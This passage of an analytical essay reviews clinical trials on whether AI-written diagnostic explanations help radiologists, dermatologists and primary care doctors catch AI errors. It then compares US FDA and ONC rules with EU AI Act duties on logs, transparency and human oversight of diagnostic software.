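The strongest result in favour of written reasoning comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues at LMU Munich, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the University of Bayreuth. The researchers randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, who had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, taken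 from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

One group had no AI, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. In one case, the patient had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, which had spread to her liver. The step-by-step version gave metastatic ocular melanoma as the diagnosis, and its reasoning covered her long-standing blindness, the mass in her eye socket and the masses in her liver. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and did not include melanoma.

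| Format | Patients GPT-4 got right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses | Accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 13 of 20 (first entry) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

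The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was right as well as its diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning also did better than those who saw the short answer, by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2). Some of that advantage may come from GPT-4's own accuracy, because it diagnosed one more patient in 20 correctly when it reasoned step by step. Radiologists adopted right diagnoses about nine times in ten, so that patient could account for up to 4.5 points. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy and still found an advantage for the reasoning. They also analyzed only the patients GPT-4 got right in all three formats or wrong in all three. For these patients, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with reasoning and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. But this analysis leaves out the patients for whom the format changed GPT-4's answer, and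 the advice may have mattered most for them.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 28 of 92 decisions (30.4%), about as often as with the short answer (34 of 120). These numbers are too small to rule out a difference of ten percentage points in either direction. LMU München's press release, *Medizinische Diagnosen*, warns that short answers as well as lists can encourage misplaced trust, but in the trial, radiologists were much more likely to follow wrong advice only when it came as a list.

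The radiologists followed 94.0% of right diagnoses with faulty reasoning and 90.8% of those with sound reasoning. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, the first figure should have been lower than the second. The published percentages imply that GPT-4's reasoning was faulty for eight of the 16 patients it diagnosed correctly and all four it misdiagnosed. Even a radiologist who spotted every fault would have found one in 12 of the 20 cases, only four of which had a wrong diagnosis. Sound reasoning was more informative in this small set, since all eight diagnoses that came with it were right.

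GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so a radiologist who copied its answers would usually have improved their score. When the AI is more accurate than its users, a format that makes them copy it more will tend to look helpful even if it doesn't help them judge the advice.

### Skin photographs for the public and for primary care physicians

A larger study by researchers at MIT, Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere had less favourable results for written explanations. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) described it in a preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about exactly ten of the 12. In the other, 153 primary care physicians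 named up to three possible diseases for each of 12 skin photographs, and the AI was correct about 79% of the time.

Participants saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, either alone or with one of three additions: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. A separate image model made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, so the explanation was post hoc.

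The public's results closely resemble the worked example. The table shows how much accuracy changed with each kind of help, in percentage points.

| The public saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation gave the best result overall but the worst when the AI was wrong. In those cases, it reduced accuracy by an estimated 4.8 points more than the prediction alone did (0.3 to 9.3), after adjusting for differences between participants. If the AI had been right about only half of the images and people had followed it at the same rates, the written explanation would have lowered their accuracy by about four points.

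In one published case, GPT-4V misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, with the explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, but irregular harmless moles can have it too. A reader who doesn't know how often harmless moles are asymmetric can confirm the asymmetry and still wrongly conclude that the mole is melanoma. Xu, Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but often applied ambiguous criteria to features that were only partly present or hard to see.

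Poor explanations also worked well when the AI was right. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. Among low-quality explanations, the written ones raised the public's accuracy by 11.7 points more than the heat maps did (4.1 to 19.2). A poor argument is unlikely to help people judge a mole, so they were probably following the AI's diagnosis. Zewe's account of the study for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

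### Were the physicians resistant to errors?

Without AI, the primary care physicians put the correct disease first for 11.5% of the photographs. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 points, and the written explanation raised it by 17.7. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation. This is true of the averages, but *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The result is better evidence that written explanations didn't help these physicians much than that they harmed them.

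Xu, Hu and colleagues also describe the physicians as resilient, because they benefited from the AI's help whether it was right or wrong. Some of this resilience may come from how the experiment measured it. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it had little room to fall, whereas the public's started at 69.7%. The physicians could also enter three diagnoses, so they could add the AI's suggestion without giving up their own.

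The lead author, Orson Xu, offers another explanation in Zewe's article, which is that clinicians start with their own diagnosis and test the AI's suggestion against what they have learned. On these photographs, the physicians' own diagnoses were usually wrong. Having an opinion may therefore have made them less willing to accept the AI's errors without helping them recognise those errors. They were also reluctant to accept its correct answers. With AI help, they put the right disease first for about a third of the photographs, when copying the AI would have been right for more than three quarters. Their caution was reasonable, because they didn't know how accurate the AI was and the researchers had chosen the images to produce that accuracy, but it led them to miss many correct diagnoses.

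Written explanations did help the physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better, Digital Health Insights reports. This could matter because a doctor who knows that a diagnosis is uncertain can order another test or call a dermatologist. For the public, written explanations made the match between confidence and accuracy worse when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* points out that doctors may then have to work out what is wrong with a patient and also talk the patient out of the AI's wrong answer.

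### Why the two trials may disagree

The difference in results between the radiologists and the primary care physicians may be partly due to chance. The dermatology study found no significant difference between predictions with and without a written explanation. The radiology trial found a difference, but its interval nearly reached zero. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for characteristics such as the radiologists' experience, the advantage of reasoning over the short answer was 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. Both sets of results are compatible with a small benefit from written reasoning.

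The two studies also made different comparisons. The short answer in the radiology trial averaged 63 words and sometimes included a brief rationale, so that trial largely compared a short explanation with one of about 190 words. The dermatology study compared a written explanation with only a prediction and a confidence score. A physician who sees "Lyme disease, 55%" has some warning that the AI may be wrong. The radiologists did not get a numerical warning.

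*Expertise and task.* The radiologists were specialists working on the type of image they read every day. If GPT-4's output described a mass in the eye socket, they could check the scan for it. The primary care physicians were reading photographs of diseases that many of them could not recognise, including a rare lymphoma of the skin. An explanation that mentions "scaly oval patches" is more useful to a doctor who knows which diseases produce them. Expertise can't fully account for the difference, though, because the radiologists followed GPT-4's lists into error more than 60% of the time.

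Whether the same model made the diagnosis and wrote the explanation could also matter. GPT-4 wrote its diagnosis and reasoning together for the radiologists, and its diagnoses were slightly more accurate when it reasoned. GPT-4V had to justify whatever the image model predicted. A system designed to justify conclusions it did not reach will produce plausible arguments for wrong ones, and DeepRare's final write-up works similarly.

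### Biased models, melanoma criteria and insulin doses

An older trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations can reveal a model's bias. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians nine cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians identified the causes correctly 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw heat maps. Deliberately biased models, including one that assigned a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when heat maps showed that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The difference of 2.3 points had a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial found no clear evidence that heat maps reduced the harm from biased models.

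Explanations based on medical criteria have had better results with specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) describes a system that looks for recognised signs of melanoma and diagnoses it if at least two are found. The listed signs therefore determine the diagnosis, much as in a concept bottleneck model. The researchers asked 116 clinicians to diagnose images first without AI, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well. The published version reports that the explanations significantly increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system. Because every clinician saw the explanations last, practice may account for some of the increase in confidence.

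In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) later measured the accuracy and tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists. The dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations than with predictions alone (P = 0.013), and the improvement was unrelated to their experience. This result is evidence against a general rule that trained clinicians do best without explanations, but it comes from specialists choosing between two diagnoses, with a short list of signs they had all learned to look for.

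A treatment study found a larger benefit for junior clinicians than for senior ones. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients and lists the ten factors that most influenced each dose. With its help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately and senior clinicians hardly improved, but both groups became more confident.

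The way He and colleagues produced the explanations could also make errors harder to catch. They used a relative of the Shapley method that also scores pairs of factors. They then added penalties for explanations that conflicted with medical guidelines, and refined the penalties until three experts agreed that the explanations made medical sense. This changed the explanations but not the model that chose the dose. If that model had learned something odd, such as giving less insulin after a particular blood test for no good reason, the explanation might leave out the factor that would alert a doctor. The doctor could then accept a bad dose because the explanation seemed plausible.

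### What reviews of the evidence add

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of people working with medical AI, 53 of which included explanations or displays of uncertainty. Thirty-eight of the 53 reported that these features made the AI easier to interpret and improved diagnostic accuracy. But 22 reported that the format mattered, with some formats increasing mental effort or leading users to rely on the AI too much. At least seven studies reported both findings.

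These counts don't show how large the benefit is or how often it occurs. A study with eight doctors counts as much as one with 800, and the 38 cover heat maps, similar cases and confidence scores as well as written reasons. Strong and colleagues also found that most studies measured short-term performance on a task and few followed what happened to patients. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 did so by asking participants about it. A doctor's statement that an explanation increased their trust doesn't show whether they trusted right answers more than wrong ones.

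In a review limited to medical imaging, Ud Din and colleagues found that similar examples and named clinical findings were associated with better decisions as well as better impressions. This fits the dermatologists' results with melanoma criteria, but it fits the public's results less well, since similar images lowered their accuracy by 17.0 points when the AI was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they classified any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. Only 12 of the 51 studies they reviewed appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians.

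Overall, this research supports giving explanations to specialists who can check them. It gives much weaker support to the claim that explanations help people reject wrong advice. One reason is that if the AI is right 80% of the time, only a fifth of the decisions in a trial test whether people catch its errors.

### Asking for the doctor's own diagnosis first

A common proposal is to make clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning physicians and members of the public to see the AI's suggestion either at the start or only after giving their own first answer. Everyone answered twice, to keep the effort equal. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion at the start.

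This remedy can have a drawback. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin images as benign or malignant, showed them an AI's advice, and let them change their answers. When the dermatologist had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 decisions (85.6%). When the dermatologist had been wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 (10.0%).

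The advice thus corrected 139 errors and introduced 82, a net gain of 57 correct answers in 5,352 decisions, or about 1%, which matches the improvement Küper and colleagues report. The dermatologists rejected most of the AI's wrong advice, but also most of the advice that would have corrected their own errors. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less. Because everyone answered before seeing the advice, the study can't show how much of this reluctance came from having already committed to an answer. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research in which suggestions improved accuracy only when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis.

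So the best order depends on which mistake is more dangerous and more common. When the system is very accurate and the doctor is inexperienced, showing the suggestion early may prevent more errors than it causes. An experienced doctor using a system that has never run at that hospital has more reason to answer before seeing the suggestion. Zewe's article suggests a third arrangement, in which the doctor gives a hypothesis and the AI then points out other conditions to consider. The dermatology study gives some support for this, because the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when a patient had atypical symptoms or the image contained something irrelevant. But this arrangement would need testing, because the radiologists who saw lists of possible diseases followed wrong advice most often.

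Spitzer and colleagues suspect that a list of five diseases seems complete, so doctors stop considering others. GPT-4 also made different mistakes in different formats, and the wrong diagnoses at the top of its lists may simply have been easier to believe. For example, "metastatic carcinoma" was wrong for the woman with the eye tumour, but close to the correct diagnosis.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 22 general practitioners 40 lung cases each, varying the AI's error rate and whether its explanation was a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. Flowcharts took the longest to use, and decision trees required the least mental effort. Trust was highest with highlighted text, which marks key evidence in its original context, although the researchers had predicted that trust would be lowest with this format.

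None of the formats had a significant effect on accuracy. The study was unlikely to detect one, because the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. They had up to 90 seconds with each case before the AI's advice appeared, and chose from only three answers. Chu and colleagues also had no group without an explanation. Their results can help a designer make an explanation quicker to read, but they can't help the designer decide whether to show one.

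### From a single rationale to a whole trace

None of these experiments showed clinicians the trace of a full multi-step system. The nearest is a Spanish trial by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, which a language model played from difficult written cases. In about half of the consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation live and passed it to one program that searched clinical guidelines and another that proposed diagnoses. The doctor saw a changing list of possible diseases with brief rationales, along with suggested questions and examinations, but did not see the searches or the messages between the programs.

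With the assistant, the doctors included the right disease among their three diagnoses in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant. One of the authors' listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

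Cusacovich and colleagues measured over-reliance more carefully than most researchers do, because they also ran the assistant hidden from the doctor and counted how often the doctor made the same mistake anyway. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of the consultations where it was visible and 38.8% of those where it was hidden. The 38.8% is a baseline for how often doctors and software make the same mistake independently, perhaps because the case is misleading. Without it, all 55.8% would look like over-reliance. The 17-point difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.09), but with only 13 doctors the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

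The trial can't show whether the rationales increased or reduced over-reliance, because every doctor who saw a suggestion also saw its rationale. It also can't show what would have happened if the doctors had been able to open the intermediate outputs.

Results for a single rationale apply only partly to a trace. The radiologists had the same description and images as GPT-4, so they could immediately check its reasoning for false statements. In the back-pain case, the rationale correctly reports what the earlier steps produced. The false statement is about a triage note that may not be on the screen, so even a doctor who is good at judging arguments could accept the fracture diagnosis. A doctor who can open the list of findings beside the note has a better chance of catching the false "no fever", but none of these trials measured how many doctors would open the list.

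A trace is also much longer. GPT-4's reasoning averaged under 200 words, while the printed MAI-DxO transcript runs to several pages. If readers treat a list of five diseases as complete, they may treat a log of searches, tests and objections as proof that the system has considered everything. But they might also notice a step that doesn't fit. The existing trials give reason to expect both effects but don't show which would be larger.

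A trial could test this by randomly assigning doctors to see one of four versions of the same case: the final diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with a rationale, the diagnosis with a list of findings linked to the notes, or the whole trace. The researchers would need cases in which the AI's reasoning went wrong at different steps, preferably through its own mistakes, since planted errors may be easier to spot. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted errors from 50% to 30%, they would need about 93 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If the AI is right 80% of the time, that means about 465 decisions per group, and more in practice because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. Including a higher proportion of wrong answers would reduce the number, but doctors might then learn to distrust the system more than they would in a clinic.

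## What the law requires clinicians to be able to review

The published trials have not settled whether doctors would catch more errors if they could see the steps in a diagnostic chain. US law already exempts some diagnostic software from medical device regulation on the ground that doctors can check its recommendations. The European Union (EU) has no such exemption. It is adding duties to log what the software does, inform its users and let people oversee it, but these will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

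### The US exemption

In 2016, Congress added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It takes decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device if the software meets four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
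3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that meets all four criteria does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The first criterion excludes any chain with a step that reads X-rays. The FDA also treats a file of a patient's genetic variants as a pattern, so by its reasoning DeepRare would be a device when it uses sequencing data. It would perhaps not be one when it works from symptoms alone. The back-pain chain meets the first two criteria, because a triage note, a single temperature and a C-reactive protein result all count as medical information.

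FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the criteria. The agency revised this guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment before the revision, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, finds that it keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

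Software that gives a single specific answer fails the third criterion, but FDA (2026) now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples include a program that reads symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values and presents one diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". But the software itself may judge whether the alternatives are improbable. The back-pain chain could rule out spinal infection because of its own false "no fever", and then show the doctor only a fracture diagnosis.

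The FDA also holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device. In the agency's examples, it would not enforce the rules against software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a course of care, but it would if the software did this for acute back pain from an injury or another emergency. The man in the constructed case, with ten days of worsening pain and no injury, falls between these examples. How the FDA treated the software would depend largely on how the developer described its intended use, because the criteria concern the software's purpose rather than a particular patient's diagnosis.

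### What the FDA asks developers to disclose

FDA recommends that developers provide four kinds of information to meet the fourth criterion. The guidance isn't binding, so developers may use another method to let professionals review the basis for the software's recommendations.

- *Purpose:* what the software is for, who should use it and for which patients.
- *Inputs:* what medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be.
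- *Method:* a plain-language account of the general approach, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, including groups of patients in whom performance is untested or varies widely.
- *The individual patient:* relevant details of this case, along with known gaps such as missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

The first three are the same for every patient, so only the last could expose the error in the back-pain case. In an FDA example, software that recommends treatments for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a guideline, and whether any expected information was missing from the record. A back-pain chain built this way would display "fever: absent" next to the guideline on fractures, and the doctor could ask the patient about it. But a developer might state only that the software reads the triage note, which identifies the input without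 showing what the software extracted from it. A warning about missing data would not reveal the error either, because "no fever" looks like a complete entry.

### Could an unfaithful rationale qualify?

The statute doesn't define "basis". If it means the evidence and arguments that support a recommendation, even an unfaithful rationale might be enough, provided the doctor can check its claims, but if it means whatever actually produced the recommendation, the rationale has to be faithful.

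Parts of the guidance favour the second reading. The FDA wants professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. It also describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The program counts as a device partly because its users can't learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". In the earlier sarcoidosis example, a consultant's letter was one such variable, and the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

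None of the four recommendations includes testing whether a rationale is faithful, for instance by changing a cited finding and rerunning the software. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing, but that would show only whether doctors understand an explanation, not whether it is true. Developers also usually decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, so software that gives unfaithful rationales could qualify in practice unless the FDA later examined it and objected.

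This gives developers an incentive to add explanations to avoid FDA review. A chain that produces a ranked list of diagnoses with no account of how it reached them fails the fourth criterion and needs review. If the developer adds a rationale, links to guidelines and a description of its validation studies, the same chain may become exempt without becoming any more accurate. This is nearly the reverse of what Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, because software with a good enough explanation can be sold without the FDA checking it. The developer should still describe its validation results, but no regulator has to confirm them before sale.

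### Model cards in health-record software

A second set of federal rules covers hospitals' patient-record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. Its HTI-1 rule required developers to disclose information about their predictive tools, such as sepsis alerts. Epic, Amazon and Google opposed the draft, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS rule goes into effect after pushback from Epic, Amazon*.

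From January 2025, the software had to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, its known risks, how well it performed in validation, and how the developer would monitor it. People often call this set of information a model card. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and suppliers to "show me the source attributes!" Developers also had to assess and manage each tool's risks.

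ONC has now withdrawn both duties through its HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, which removes the source attributes and the risk-management requirements from 28 December (National Law Review, *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, 2026). The final rule drops 14 of the 60 certification criteria, fewer than the 34 ONC had proposed, but it still removes the model cards.

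A model card would not have exposed the false "no fever", because it describes a tool in general, not its work on one patient. It might have shown a hospital beforehand that the developer had never tested the extraction step on patients who had taken paracetamol.

### The EU's duties on logs, information and oversight

Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that certain EU product laws require an outside body to assess before sale. These laws include the two regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests. Under the current device rules, software that informs a diagnosis generally needs this assessment, so most diagnostic chains would count as high-risk, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

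Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs have to help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after sale and monitor its operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It doesn't specify whether a diagnostic chain's log must contain the triage note and the list of findings, or only the time and the final answer. A regulator could argue that nobody can identify the risk in the back-pain case without the note and the findings, but a supplier could read the text differently. The supplier and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, so the logs may be gone if a patient complains a year later.

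Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any features that help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not clearly require an explanation of each diagnosis.

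Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. A screen that shows the extracted findings next to the note would serve these aims well, though a supplier might argue that a rationale and a button for rejecting the diagnosis are enough.

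These three articles were due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date to 2 August 2028. It also postponed the date for the separate list of sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties don't apply to products already on the market before these dates unless their design later changes significantly. Replacing the language model inside a chain might count as such a change. In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 12 to 14 would not apply directly. Similar duties could then apply to devices only through further rules under device law.

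### Does the patient have a right to an explanation?

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital, not the software's supplier, would owe the explanation.

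But the right under Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and diagnostic devices are high-risk under product laws, so a patient with a wrong diagnosis normally has no claim. The most relevant exception is emergency triage, because Annex III includes systems that decide the order in which emergency patients receive care. If a hospital also used the back-pain chain to decide who should see a doctor first, and it put the man at the back of the queue, he could ask why. An honest answer might mention the supposed absence of fever, which he would know was wrong.

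He may have another route through EU data protection law, which lets people request a copy of their personal data and correct errors in it. The list of findings is information about him, so he could probably obtain it if he suspected that it existed and the hospital or supplier had kept it.

### The fever case under both sets of rules

If the same chain were sold in both places, these rules would result in the following documents. The EU entries assume that the duties for devices will apply from August 2028, as currently planned.

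| Document | Who could see it | Would it reveal the false "no fever"? |
|---|---|---|
| US product description (FDA guidance) | Doctor and hospital | No |
| US patient-specific output (FDA guidance) | Doctor | Yes, if it lists the extracted findings |
| US source attributes (until 28 December 2026) | Clinical users of the record software | No |
| EU instructions for use (Article 13) | Hospital and its staff | No, but they could warn that extraction sometimes reverses a finding |
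| EU logs (Article 12) | Whoever holds them, and regulators on request | Only if they contain both the note and the list |
| EU oversight tools (Article 14) | Doctor | Only if the designer chose to show the list |

The treating doctor depends on the second and last rows, which both leave the developer a good deal of choice about what to show. The logs could help investigators later, but Article 12 gives neither the doctor nor the patient a right to read them. In the US, none of the FDA's four recommendations for exempt software includes keeping a log. In a lawsuit, a court could order a supplier to hand over its records, but only if the supplier had kept any.

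### Too weak, or unworkable?

Most commenters on ONC's plan opposed dropping the model cards, Nonalgorithmic reports. In a letter, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI tools without standard information from developers, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

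ONC replied that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for a federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit when it first proposed the change. The government expects the rule as a whole, including the change to the cards, to save $1.55 billion.

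The point about clinicians is probably right, since a doctor with only a minute has little use for a description of training data. But some commenters argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety, and low use at the bedside is a poor measure of the cards' value to those staff. ONC's appeal to the FDA is also weak for software that meets the four criteria, because the FDA doesn't review that software. Nonalgorithmic concludes that for many tools inside the health record, the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum. A chain that misread fever equally often in every group of patients might comply with that rule.

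Nonalgorithmic contrasts this with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human reviewers raised the figure to 84%. If the reviewers overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests it had not. These decisions concerned coverage, not diagnosis, but they show why records of human corrections are worth keeping. The public learned of the reversals only because the government had kept them on record and a lawsuit forced the records' release.

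Developers can fairly object that some duties are hard to meet. A company that builds a chain on another firm's language model can't describe training data that the firm keeps secret, or log reasoning that the firm withholds. The FDA asks for a long list of disclosures but also tells developers to avoid overloading the reader. In Europe, device makers already prepare technical files and clinical evidence under device law, so a second set of requirements may duplicate paperwork without making the software safer. Ghassemi and colleagues' warning against compulsory explanations also applies, because a supplier required to explain every diagnosis can easily comply with fluent text that nobody has tested.

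That objection is weaker against a duty to show and store intermediate outputs. The back-pain chain already passes its list of findings to the search step, so the supplier could display and save the list without access to the language model's hidden reasoning. Neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act clearly requires suppliers to do so.

Hospitals can ask for this information in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and requesting them again whenever the model changes. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) also predicts that contracts will replace many of the old certification requirements, and reports commenters' fears that suppliers will sell the removed features as premium options. A large hospital group may be able to refuse such terms, but a small rural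 hospital probably has less bargaining power and fewer staff to check what it receives. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, which the government could propose before the end of 2026.
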